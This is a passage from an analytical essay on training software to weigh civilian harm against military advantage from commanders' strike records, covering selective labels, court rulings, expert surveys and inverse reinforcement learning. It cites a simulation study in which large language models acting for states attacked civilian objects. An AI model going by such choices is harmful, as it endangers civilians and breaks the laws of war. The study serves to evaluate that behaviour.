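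The same two difficulties arise with missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only under two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision must be unrelated to how the case would have turned out. Second, every kind of case must have a real chance of selection. Commanders see details on live video that are never entered in the data, which breaks the first condition, and a strike with forty expected deaths may have no chance of approval, which would break the second.

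*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes when the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if their agreement suggests they are right. But commanders may all refuse strikes with one expected death because they were ordered to, and their agreement would then be evidence of the order.

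A more modest approach is to report results under a range of assumptions. Rambachan and Ludwig repeated their test under different assumptions about how much riskier the jailed defendants were than the released ones, up to a factor of ten. An analyst could check whether a conclusion about forecasts still holds if refused strikes would have killed half or twice as many people as predicted.

### Comparing strict and lenient commanders

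Comparing judges works because of how courts assign cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment as an instrumental variable. This requires that cases go to decision-makers at random, that the decision-makers differ in how they decide, and that the choice of decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only through the decision.

Commanders very probably differ in how permissive they are, but strikes are far from randomly assigned to them. A strike goes to whoever is responsible for the area and has the authority to approve it, and the casualty limits require high-harm strikes to go to higher headquarters. A general who approves 40% of the proposals she receives may therefore be more permissive than a colonel who approves 95% of his, because her cases may be much harder.

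The last condition fails as well. A released defendant is the same man whichever judge released him, but a commander also decides how a strike is carried out. One might hit a target at noon with a large bomb, and another might hit it at three in the morning with a small one. Their strikes may have different death tolls even if they would approve exactly the same targets.

Commanders also have different information. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* models judges who differ both in the information they receive and in how much evidence they require. A headquarters with more drones might approve more strikes because it can confirm that buildings are empty, and an analyst who mistook this for leniency would get the comparison backwards.

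### What a force can randomise

The cleanest solution in other fields is to accept some cases at random and see what happens. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse, absorb the losses and learn from the results. A presentation by IBM Research (2021) treats this as a trade-off between losses now and better decisions later.

The law forbids a commander to carry out a strike she has judged would cause excessive harm, even to improve the dataset, because a better dataset is not a military advantage. Researchers could use the resulting deaths only to check the forecast of harm, not to learn how she weighed that harm against the military advantage.

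A force can, however, choose at random which commanders review strike proposals. It could give the same hundred proposals to several commanders and record their decisions without acting on them. That would remove differences in which cases the commanders see and what information they have, but they would know that their decisions had no effect.

It could also require advisers to write up a random tenth of the strikes they reject. In the example, the commander would read 30 of the 300 and say whether she would have approved each one, knowing that no attack could follow. If she would have approved six, the best estimate is that she would have approved 60 of the 300. The 95% interval is wide, from about 17 to 103. If the other approval rates are exact, that range puts her own weight on harm between roughly 2.5 and 3.5, compared with 1.35 from the original files.

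## Does an approved strike count as a lawful one?

A force that logged every proposed strike would learn a lot about what its commanders accept, but it could not tell from the log which strikes were lawful. Commanders can approve unlawful strikes and reject lawful ones, so software trained on their approvals can give sound legal advice only if approval usually matches lawfulness.

### What approvals and refusals leave open

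A commander may approve an unlawful strike because she misjudged the balance between harm and advantage. A proportionate strike can also be unlawful, for example if a smaller bomb would have done the same job with less harm.

Sometimes an approved strike may be unlawful because of how its civilian deaths were forecast. Just Security describes how the Israeli military estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone and Wi-Fi use across the whole neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have left, staff assumed that five people remained in a building that normally housed ten, and they typically didn't watch the building to check. An analyst would enter five expected deaths for such a strike. A lawyer might accept five deaths for that target but still consider the strike unlawful because nobody checked the building, and the formula has no variable for whether anyone did.

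Refusals say even less about the law. A commander may turn down a lawful strike because of cloud, because she needs the aircraft elsewhere, or because her orders are stricter than the law. In an invented set of 1,000 proposals, the two questions might divide like this:

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 40 |
| Refused | 150 | 50 |

Treating approved strikes as lawful and all others as unlawful gives the right answer in 810 of 1,000 cases. But it counts 40 of the 90 unlawful strikes as lawful, and three-quarters of the strikes it marks as unlawful were lawful.

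Nobody can fill in this table for a real force, because that would require an independent determination of which strikes were lawful. Without one, a high score only shows that the software agrees with the commanders. If every headquarters misread the proportionality rule in the same way, a formula fitted to their decisions could still predict those decisions almost perfectly.

A better form could ask the commander separately whether the strike would be lawful and whether she wants to carry it out. A refusal because of cloud cover would then no longer look like a legal judgement. This wouldn't help much with unlawful approvals, since a commander who approves an unlawful strike usually thinks it is lawful.

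### Why the results do not settle it

Chapa's *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* uses two terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An evidence-relative judgement, which is the kind the law requires, depends on the evidence available to the decision-maker at the time. A fact-relative judgement depends on what actually happened.

In *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, traces this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic. Rendulic was a German general whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated. He believed that Russian forces were close behind him. They weren't, so in hindsight the destruction had no military purpose. The judges nevertheless acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because they assessed the situation as it had appeared to him. The case concerned military necessity,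 but Nasu treats the principle as central to any later review of targeting.

Results from many strikes can show whether the forecasts were accurate, but not whether the targets justified the number of deaths forecast, which is what the weighting has to determine.

Reviewers who know the result of a strike may find it hard to ignore. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment to test whether lay people, legal experts and people with field experience show this bias when they assess a past military decision. A ministry that asked lawyers to label old files could avoid the problem by first removing the results and anything that hints at them, such as a later compensation claim.

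### What courts have decided

Very few court judgments depend on whether the expected harm was excessive, so they provide little ground truth, even though judges are independent and give reasons. In a reply printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, the legal scholar Amichai Cohen writes that no international criminal court had ever convicted anyone for excessive harm as such. In the few convictions he counts as proportionality cases, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

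The case of Ante Gotovina came close. He was a Croatian general who commanded troops in Operation Storm, the 1995 offensive that retook territory held by Croatian Serbs. In 2011, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. They found, among other things, that Croatian artillery had fired twelve shells at an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić might have been, and that the risk to civilians was excessive in relation to the military advantage.

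The appeals judges acquitted Gotovina in 2012 by three votes to two. They criticised the finding about the apartment because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or established what damage and casualties the shells had caused. Most of the argument, though, was about the trial judges' assumption that shells landing more than 200 metres from a military target had not been aimed at it. All five appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had not justified that distance.

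A dataset compiled in 2011 would therefore have recorded the shelling of the apartment as disproportionate, but two years later there would have been no reliable way to label it, because the appeals judges didn't say how much risk would have been acceptable. The case also contains no figure for calculating a weight.

Other well-known rulings on shelling dealt with different questions. According to Nasu, the tribunal found that rockets fired at Zagreb in 1995 were indiscriminate because of their characteristics and the range at which Serb forces fired them. In another case, its appeals judges rejected the idea that using home-made mortars showed an intention to attack civilians. Such rulings may help teach a system which weapons are too inaccurate to use on a town, but they don't compare lives with military advantage.

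The 2000 report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia also doesn't establish that each of the campaign's thousands of strikes was lawful. The committee advised the prosecutor not to open an investigation into either the campaign as a whole or particular incidents. In each case it thought that the law was not clear enough or that investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. It did assess some strikes, including the bombing of the Serbian state television station in Belgrade, which killed between ten and seventeen people. It wrote that the civilian deaths were high but did not appear clearly disproportionate, assuming that the station was a lawful target.

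High standards of proof cause the same difficulty. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the commission that ruled on war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia required clear and convincing evidence. Suppose a court convicts only when it is at least 95% sure, and it hears a hundred cases, each with a 70% chance that the attack was unlawful. It will acquit every defendant, but labelling all hundred attacks as lawful would be wrong in about 70 cases. In training data, "no violation proven" is therefore closer to a missing label than to a label of "lawful".

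More rulings may come. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian defence officials on charges that include causing excessive incidental harm. But a warrant is only an accusation, and even several convictions would probably concern extreme cases, where commanders least need advice from a trained system.

### The law in operations and in court

Nasu distinguishes two ways of applying the law of armed conflict. In operations, armed forces turn it into training, instructions and supervision, so that people make lawful decisions under pressure. In adjudication, a court or commission looks back at an attack to punish someone, award compensation or establish what happened. He argues that the two increasingly diverge, even where everyone agrees on what the rule means, because outside reviewers face practical limits that commanders do not. They often lack the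 intelligence behind the decision. The attack itself may have destroyed the evidence that a building had a military use, or the enemy may have removed it.

Labels taken from approvals would therefore record what a force thought lawful before the attack, while labels taken from judgments would record what outsiders could prove afterwards. An analyst who mixed them would be training the system on answers to two different questions.

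Nasu is most critical of reviewers who infer a violation from the damage. His example is the UN's Goldstone Report on Israel's 2008–09 operation in Gaza, which relied on the number of civilian casualties to find attacks on police stations disproportionate. He makes a similar complaint about a Dutch case. In June 2007, Dutch forces fighting at Chora in Afghanistan bombed a quala, a walled residential compound. In 2022 a civil court in The Hague ruled the bombing indiscriminate because there was too little information for a reasonable commander to treat the compound as a military target. A joint investigation by the UN and Afghanistan's human rights commission had earlier concluded that the force used at Chora was not disproportionate.

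These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about whether the target was lawful and the other is about whether the harm was excessive. But a dataset with a single "lawful" column could record only one of them.

Nasu thinks the Dutch court's approach shifts the burden of proof to the government. This is a fair concern in a criminal trial, but in a civil case the government is often the only party that has the targeting records. If missing records always counted in its favour, it would have less reason to keep the good records that the learning proposal needs.

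He prefers reviewers to look for patterns. One strike without reconnaissance may have been unavoidable, but repeatedly attacking without reconnaissance and with unsuitable weapons can be evidence that a force isn't taking proper care. An auditor could search strike records for such patterns without settling the proportionality weighting, because a file can show whether a drone flew over the target.

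Armed forces' investigators have access to the secret evidence, but they work for the organisation they are judging, and American casualty reviews aren't designed to determine whether the expected harm was excessive. Outsiders may wait a long time for anything better. Lawfare reports that some experts refused to draw firm conclusions about particular attacks in Gaza, even ones that killed very many civilians, because nobody had seriously investigated them on the ground. Lawfare instead examines Israel's official statements to infer how its military understands proportionality. The statements are useful evidence of practice, but they don't establish whether the practice is lawful.

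### What experts say when asked for a number

If courts and investigators can't provide enough answers, experts could label the cases. In *Unreliable Protection* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably experts apply the proportionality rule. The 2019 report by Statman and colleagues gives detailed results from the same experiment.

The researchers recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The academics came from eleven countries, and about 70% of them considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and more than 60% had combat experience.

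Each participant read about two attacks in a war between states, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small airbase. They also read that no less harmful way existed to achieve the same advantage, so that they would not confuse proportionality with the duty to avoid unnecessary harm. Participants who considered the target lawful could then say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths they specified. They could also say they had no reasoned answer.

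The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the basic idea of the rule. But the people who named a number disagreed widely. The table gives the median and the range covered by the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Airbase: median | Airbase: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
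| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

A quarter of the academics who named a number would accept no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, while another quarter would accept at least 500. Even the answers at the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019).

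Nationality made a large difference. The middle half of the American officers' answers for the headquarters spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. Among both officers and academics, Americans gave higher numbers and agreed less with one another. The researchers link the two findings to a known tendency for people to become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow. To allow for this, they divided each group's range by its median and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a ratio of no more than 1 would show reasonable agreement. No national group met this threshold for either target. The ratios ran from 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same target.

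The researchers also varied details that should not have mattered. Some participants first considered an attack that would kill 30 civilians, and this number influenced the later answers of the academics and the public. The order of the targets also affected the academics' answers. The researchers found neither effect among the officers, but they could have missed a modest one because only 99 officers named a number for each target.

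On average, individual officers and academics accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule would suggest, but members of the public didn't do so reliably. Yet the officers' median was 50 deaths for both targets. A system trained to reproduce that median would value the enemy's main headquarters no more than a small airbase, missing the difference in the officers' individual answers.

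In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, co-author Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes looking for a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," he says. The coefficient is a weighting, which the researchers had hoped the experts would help them find.

### How much of the disagreement is about values?

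The experiment may exaggerate how much commanders would disagree about a real strike. In another reply printed with the report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes some of the spread to different estimates of what the attacks would achieve. One officer may have thought losing the headquarters would end the war, while another may have expected the enemy to replace it by morning. Researchers could test this by telling participants how long the enemy would take to recover. If the range of answers then shrank from 30–200 to, say, 40–70, much of the disagreement would have been about the expected advantage.

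Some participants may also have answered a moral question and others a legal one, since the researchers asked what they judged permissible and many of the academics were philosophers. But the researchers found no real difference between academic disciplines, which counts against this explanation.

Kremnitzer suggests that the remaining disagreement comes from the vagueness of the rule and from conflicting moral intuitions. The targeted-killings experiment in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* supports the point about moral intuitions. Its invented cases combined four levels of military importance with four levels of harm, making sixteen versions. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that hawkish respondents had, on average, a 90.9% chance of judging a plan proportionate, compared with 78.1% for centrists and 52.1% for doves. All the groups were more likely to judge a plan proportionate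 when military importance was higher and less likely when harm was greater, and the researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to those facts.

In the logistic model, this pattern could mean that hawks and doves give similar weights to advantage and harm but differ in their general readiness to approve. Their log-odds of approval differ by about 2.2, which equals about 5.5 deaths at the earlier example's weight of 0.4 per expected death. If a hawk reached even odds at 6.5 expected deaths for a target scored 3, a dove would reach them at about one. Each would accept three more deaths for each further step of advantage. The real experiment didn't measure harm on this scale, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest that experts could agree on how many more deaths each step of advantage justifies and still disagree on the limit for a given target, and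 the limit matters more for judging whether a particular strike is lawful.

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan discussed the earlier experiment's implications in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) but did not replicate the experiment. They doubt that experts can give practical guidance on proportionality and suggest approaching it through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good decision-maker. A useful independent replication would ask officers from other countries about more ordinary targets, since few commanders will ever decide whether to bomb an enemy's main headquarters.

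Cohen takes a more practical view and would judge commanders mainly by whether they gathered the available intelligence, planned to reduce harm, warned civilians where possible and investigated afterwards. These duties are easier to check than a number, though they leave room for judgement. But a commander could do all this and still have to decide whether to launch a strike that will kill ten civilians. Cohen's approach would probably make such decisions rarer, but it offers no guidance on those that remain.

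### What a panel's average would mean

A ministry could still ask a panel of lawyers to judge hundreds of invented strikes and train software on the combined answers. Averaging works well when people are estimating the same thing and make independent errors. If twenty-five people guess the length of a bridge and each is typically wrong by ten metres in either direction, their average will typically be wrong by about two metres.

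When people disagree about values, a panel's verdict depends largely on who selects its members. At the rates in the targeted-killings experiment, a panel with four hawks for every dove would judge an average plan proportionate 83% of the time. With the mix reversed, the figure would be 60%. Adding more people in the same proportions would make either figure more precise but would not show which panel was right.

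A simple average can also give absurd results. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the officers' mean limit was 11,448 civilian deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the airbase, although both medians were 50. A single answer of a million among 99 ordinary ones would produce a mean of about the headquarters figure. A program trained on the means would permit an attack that killed thousands of civilians and would value the small airbase more highly than the headquarters. Medians avoid this, but they don't show how much the individual answers differ.

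Kremnitzer proposes making up for the missing case law with guided trials, in which experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges would work through different kinds of cases. The trials would produce better training material than a questionnaire, because the material would include reasons and the participants would have to answer objections. The results might also become more consistent if later trials followed earlier ones. This agreement would come from convention, as much of the law's predictability does, but it would still depend on who took part in the first trials.

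He also suggests asking what loss among our own civilians we would accept if the enemy expected the same military advantage. A panel's organisers could turn this into a test by giving half the members a case in which their own air force attacks a foreign town, and the other half the same case with the countries reversed. If the first half accepted 40 deaths and the second only ten, the panel would have a bias that adding similar people would not remove.

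Israeli officers in the experiment were stricter than the Americans, but +972 Magazine's anonymous sources later said that the Israeli military had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a single senior Hamas commander. Although the targets and circumstances differed from those in the experiment, the reports are a reason to doubt that a force's peacetime answers to invented cases would predict what it does in a war.

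### One answer or a range?

The legal test gives commanders some room for judgement, so a learned range would fit it better than a single limit. The officers' answers for the headquarters could be divided into three bands. At forecasts of up to 30 deaths, at least about three-quarters of those who named a number would accept the strike. Above 200, at most about a quarter would. In between, the software would report that experienced officers disagree and would leave the decision to the commander.

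This would be more honest than answering "proportionate" or "disproportionate" at 50. It might also work well enough for many ordinary strikes, because people who can't agree on an exact limit often agree about cases far below it. Two officers whose limits are 60 and 400 would both answer "proportionate" at 10.

However, somebody would have to choose where the bands begin and end. The test is what a reasonable commander *could* have concluded, so a strike may be lawful even if most commanders would refuse it. Perhaps support from a quarter of the panel is enough, or even a tenth. But if any support at all were enough, almost every attack would be lawful, because one officer apparently answered a million. To exclude him, the organisers need some idea of which answers are unreasonable, and they convened the panel partly because they lacked one. A million is easy to exclude, but 500 is harder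 because it was within the middle half of the academics' answers, and the range was supposed to settle that kind of question.

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that the rule can still exclude extreme cases, and suggest that states might refrain from attacking in doubtful ones unless they face an existential threat. Software could follow this policy by advising against every strike whose proportionality is disputed. The limit would then depend on a decision about how to treat doubt, and on whether the government considers the country's survival at stake, which governments at war may be quick to claim.

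### A benchmark without correct answers

Testing a finished system raises the same problem. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which large language models acted for countries in conflict and chose military actions over several turns. The study compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

Two of his measures count attacks on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses. The other two record the mean and maximum "simulated non-combatant casualty value", which he adapted from the non-combatant casualty value in military doctrine to quantify a model's tolerance for civilian harm.

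All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, with a mean casualty value of 17.6. Across the models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones.

The results on civilian objects are easier to interpret, because a model that deliberately attacks a purely civilian object has broken a rule that involves no weighting. A higher casualty value is harder to judge, because the later targets may also have been more important. Drinkall says that he is not comparing the models with objectively correct responses, and that decisions in conflict rarely have a single right answer. His casualty measures can help a buyer compare how much harm different models tolerate in the same simulation, but they cannot show how much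 harm is lawful.

If a defence ministry used its own casualty limits as the pass mark, the result would depend on how much authority senior officials had left to local commanders. The mean scores of LLaMA and Gemini would both pass under the American limit of 30 reported for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and fail under the limit of 1 reported for Afghanistan in 2009, although the models' behaviour and the proportionality rule would be the same in both cases. If the ministry had also trained the model on decisions made under one of those limits, a pass would mainly show that the model had learned the limit.

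Some tests can reveal a fault in a model even if nobody knows the correct weighting. The researchers who questioned the academics and officers checked whether their answers were sensitive to military value and unaffected by irrelevant details, and testers can check a model in the same way. They could raise the expected civilian deaths while keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the model ever becomes more willing to strike. They could also change the order of the targets or mention an irrelevant number first, and see whether its answers change. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because the officers did well on both counts and still disagreed about how many civilians an attack could lawfully kill.

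## Why can the same decisions fit different weights?

Even a complete and honest record of a commander's decisions would fit several explanations of what she was trying to achieve. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described this as a key issue for the method, because a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice. The set even includes a reward of zero for everything. A commander who cared about nothing would find every decision equally good, so whatever she did would count as optimal.

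More realistic explanations can also fit the same decisions. The invented commander from the first section accepted three expected deaths but not four on a strike scored 6 for advantage, and one but not two on a strike scored 2. A rate of one death for every two points of advantage fits her choices, but so does any rate between one and three deaths for every four points, if her general readiness to approve changes to match. For a target scored 10, which she never faced, her limit would be about four deaths at the lowest rate and about seven at the highest.

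Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. In this example, such a rule would put the line halfway between her approvals and refusals, at one death for every two points. This is a sensible convention, but it adds no evidence about her. More decisions close to her limit would narrow the range, but some other ambiguities would remain however many decisions she made.

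### What unlimited data can settle

Weights are identifiable if unlimited data would narrow them down to one set. The prospects for this are fairly good when each decision is a one-off with some randomness. If a commander approves a certain kind of strike 90% of the time, the logistic model gives approving it a reward 2.2 higher than refusing it. Rewards of 2.2 and zero fit the data as well as rewards of 12.2 and ten, but both pairs lead to the same choices.

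The difference matters once one decision leads to another, because a reward for being in a situation affects whether she tries to reach it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. With 100 situations and three options in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply only 200 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 100%. The other 100 numbers are free. An analyst can assign any value she likes to each situation and still find rewards that reproduce the choices perfectly. Without discounting, and with the randomness set as in the earlier examples, their formula becomes

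reward of an option = ln(its probability) + value of the present situation − expected value of the next situation.

The earlier example of the commander who could wait an hour illustrates this. If she waited, there was an even chance that most of the civilians would leave or that she would lose the target, and she waited 70% of the time. Waiting carried no penalty in that example, and the formula gives the same result: −0.36 + 1.88 − 1.52 = 0.

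If we now add 2 to the value of the situation in which the civilians have left, the expected value of the next situation rises by 1, so the formula gives waiting a reward of −1. These rewards describe a different commander, who dislikes waiting and is glad when civilians get away, whether or not she then strikes. Yet in every situation in the example, she waits, strikes and refuses exactly as often as the first commander.

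The two commanders decide differently when conditions change. If the force loses most of its drones and the chance of a clear strike after an hour falls to 10%, the first commander waits 40% of the time and strikes immediately 30% of the time, while the second waits 23% of the time and strikes immediately 38%. A system that had learned the wrong commander's reward would match the old files perfectly but strike too often or too rarely in the new conditions.

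Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a further ambiguity when rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose a strike has an even chance of killing ten civilians or none. One reward function could give a penalty of 4 for ten deaths and 0 for none, while another could give a penalty of 2 in both cases. The expected penalty is 2 under either function, so the commander's choices can't show which one is right. If better intelligence later cuts the chance of ten deaths to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 under the first function but stays at 2 under the second.

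Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the chances of the outcomes change, this freedom lets the learned reward take practically any value. Their result assumes that every outcome can have its own reward. A formula that assigns the same penalty to each death rules out the second function, so a ministry that used one would avoid this problem, provided that commanders do treat deaths that way.

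Skalse and colleagues also find that nearly all common kinds of data are good enough for a machine that only has to act well in the setting where it learned. Recent theory has made the estimates more precise but has not removed the ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves how accurately a limited sample can reconstruct one reward that the mathematician chooses from the set of rewards that fit.

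### Goals and mistakes

So far the commander's decisions have followed her weighting, apart from some random variation. Real commanders also make systematic mistakes, and an analyst who sees only their decisions has to work out which parts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no analyst can do this from behaviour alone.

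They split every explanation into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and biases. An explanation fits if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed decisions. Their first result, which is nearly trivial, is that every reward has a planner that fits, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed decisions anyway. Without assumptions about planners, the decisions therefore provide no information about the reward. If a system had to act on such data, then for any policy it followed, some possible reward would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

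The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The table applies their argument to a commander who approves strikes with few expected deaths and refuses those with many, and every row predicts the same decisions.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Military success with little civilian harm | Sensibly, with some human errors |
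| Nothing | By a fixed rule that matches his record |
| To give exactly the answers in his record | He takes whatever he wants most at that moment |
| To avoid the answers in his record | He takes whatever he wants least |
| Military failure with much civilian harm | As in the first row, but with every preference reversed |

The middle three rows are absurd but short. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the decisions, and these contain hardly anything else. The first row is longer because it has to describe his errors in detail. A full account would have to include, for example, that people who have just seen an irrelevant number let it influence how much they will pay for something, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The last row is about as long as the first, since it differs only by two minus signs. A preference for simplicity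 would therefore favour the absurd explanations over the realistic one, and wouldn't distinguish the realistic one from its opposite.

A program's length depends on the computer language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could devise a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But the designer would have to know the true explanation first, and the absurd explanations stay short in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that realistic explanations must be longer is less well established. They call it a conjecture and support it with examples, such as people's disagreements about which choices are rational. The reversed explanation would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false.

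A better reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these assumptions from the decisions alone, but a programmer can write them in. For strikes, assuming that "commanders don't want civilians to die" and that "trained officers usually get easy choices right" would rule out every row of the table except the first, and few people would object to either assumption.

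I think a defence ministry should take the theorem to mean that the software needs assumptions about commanders, and that someone has to be accountable for those assumptions.

 Those two assumptions leave plenty of ordinary mistakes in place, and a single one can double the limit that a system learns.

### The halved estimate

A commander might refuse to attack a certain kind of target if he expects more than five civilian deaths. His headquarters might estimate deaths from a register of residents that omits displaced families who have moved in, so that its estimates are half what they should be. If a ministry recalculates the estimates years later with a better method before training a system on the files, a strike that he expected to kill five civilians will be recorded as killing ten. The system will then infer from his approvals and refusals that his limit was ten.

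The ministry then gives the system accurate estimates for new strikes. The system recommends approving a strike with eight expected deaths. The commander would have refused that strike if he had seen the accurate estimate. Previously, his screen would have shown four expected deaths, and he would have approved the strike without realising how many people were there.

A commander who accepts up to five deaths but expects half as many as the corrected file records would make the same decisions as one who accepts up to ten and expects the recorded number. In the logistic model, the first commander's weight of 0.4 for each death he expected is therefore estimated as 0.2 for each death in the corrected file, and his trade-off of three deaths per step of advantage is estimated as six. Adding ten thousand files with the same fault would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

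Keeping the figure from his screen would fix this case, but it would create the opposite error for a colleague who knows that the register misses people and mentally doubles every figure. She also stops when her screen shows five, knowing that she is accepting ten deaths. The screen figures would make her appear twice as strict as she is, while the corrected figures would make the first commander appear twice as permissive as he is. To avoid both errors, the analyst needs to know how many deaths each of them believed a strike would cause.

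### When the model of the commander is slightly wrong

The false estimate is one example of misspecification, an error in the analyst's model of how commanders turn aims into decisions. Every such model is wrong to some degree, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how much these errors matter.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that a model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error in its assumptions about how people choose. A model in which people choose better options more often is more robust. If the person chooses the best option most often, it recovers a reward that correctly identifies the best choices, even if his mistakes follow a different pattern from the one assumed. It also still works if he is more erratic than the analyst thought. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about what actions lead to, or about how much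 the person discounts the future.

That result required the learned reward to have exactly the right best choices. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found no guarantee that a small error in the assumptions leads to similar best choices. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank every possible policy in the same order, to 1. However small the error about what actions lead to or about the discount rate, the distance can reach at least 0.5, which they regard as very large.

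Very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. A commander with a weight of 0.001 against each expected death would approve nearly the same strikes as one with a weight of 0.001 in favour of it, and a few clerical errors could make one commander's record match the other's. Commanders who respond strongly to expected deaths are much easier to tell apart.

These are worst cases over an enormous range of possible rewards, so they don't predict how far wrong a particular study would go. In the halved-estimate example, a factor-of-two error in the beliefs caused a factor-of-two error in the weight. That is bad, but the simple formula kept the error from growing. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true one is still among them. If commanders consider the fiftieth death worse than the first, a formula with one fixed weight per death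 excludes their true reward.

The distinction between random and systematic error also applies to tired officers and military hierarchies, though their theorems don't deal with either. If fatigue only makes a commander more erratic, his approval rates move towards 50% and the trade-off stays the same. If it makes him approve whatever the staff recommend, the trade-off may stay the same but his limit will shift. With the earlier weights, he has even odds of approving a target scored 3 at 6.5 expected deaths. If he approves everything at the end of long shifts, and those decisions are a quarter of his total, his overall approval rate for that target falls to 50% at about 8.2 deaths instead.

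An officer with three minutes to decide may look only at the target's priority, and a formula fitted to his hurried decisions would give civilian deaths almost no weight. The analyst could fit hurried and unhurried decisions separately, but she would then have to decide which set shows what he values. Most people would choose the unhurried set, but that choice rests on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because nothing in the files marks the hurried decisions as mistakes.

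Deference is harder to detect. Suppose a colonel approves anything the general's office marks urgent, and urgent targets also tend to have high advantage scores. The weight on advantage will then partly reflect his obedience, and he will appear to accept more deaths for each step of advantage than he would if he decided freely.

Group decisions may have no single set of weights behind them. If a commander would accept ten deaths, his legal adviser would accept six, and both must approve a strike, the record shows a limit of six. If a new adviser would accept eight, the learned limit rises to eight although the commander hasn't changed. If three officers vote, two-to-one majorities might prefer striking now to waiting, waiting to refusing, and refusing to striking now. No set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because each option would have to score higher than itself.

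### Accurate predictions from the wrong facts

A system that only copies decisions doesn't need to work out what commanders want, but it can still rely on the wrong facts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a program that learns to drive by watching a person. The camera images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The same program drives well when the dashboard is hidden.

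They found the same pattern in experiments with simple control tasks and video games. When imitators could also see the expert's previous action, they needed far more examples to perform as well as those that couldn't, or never did. In the game Pong, the imitator with this extra information was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't seen, but it played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a program that could see the car's past positions predicted the driver better than one that couldn't, but drove barely half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

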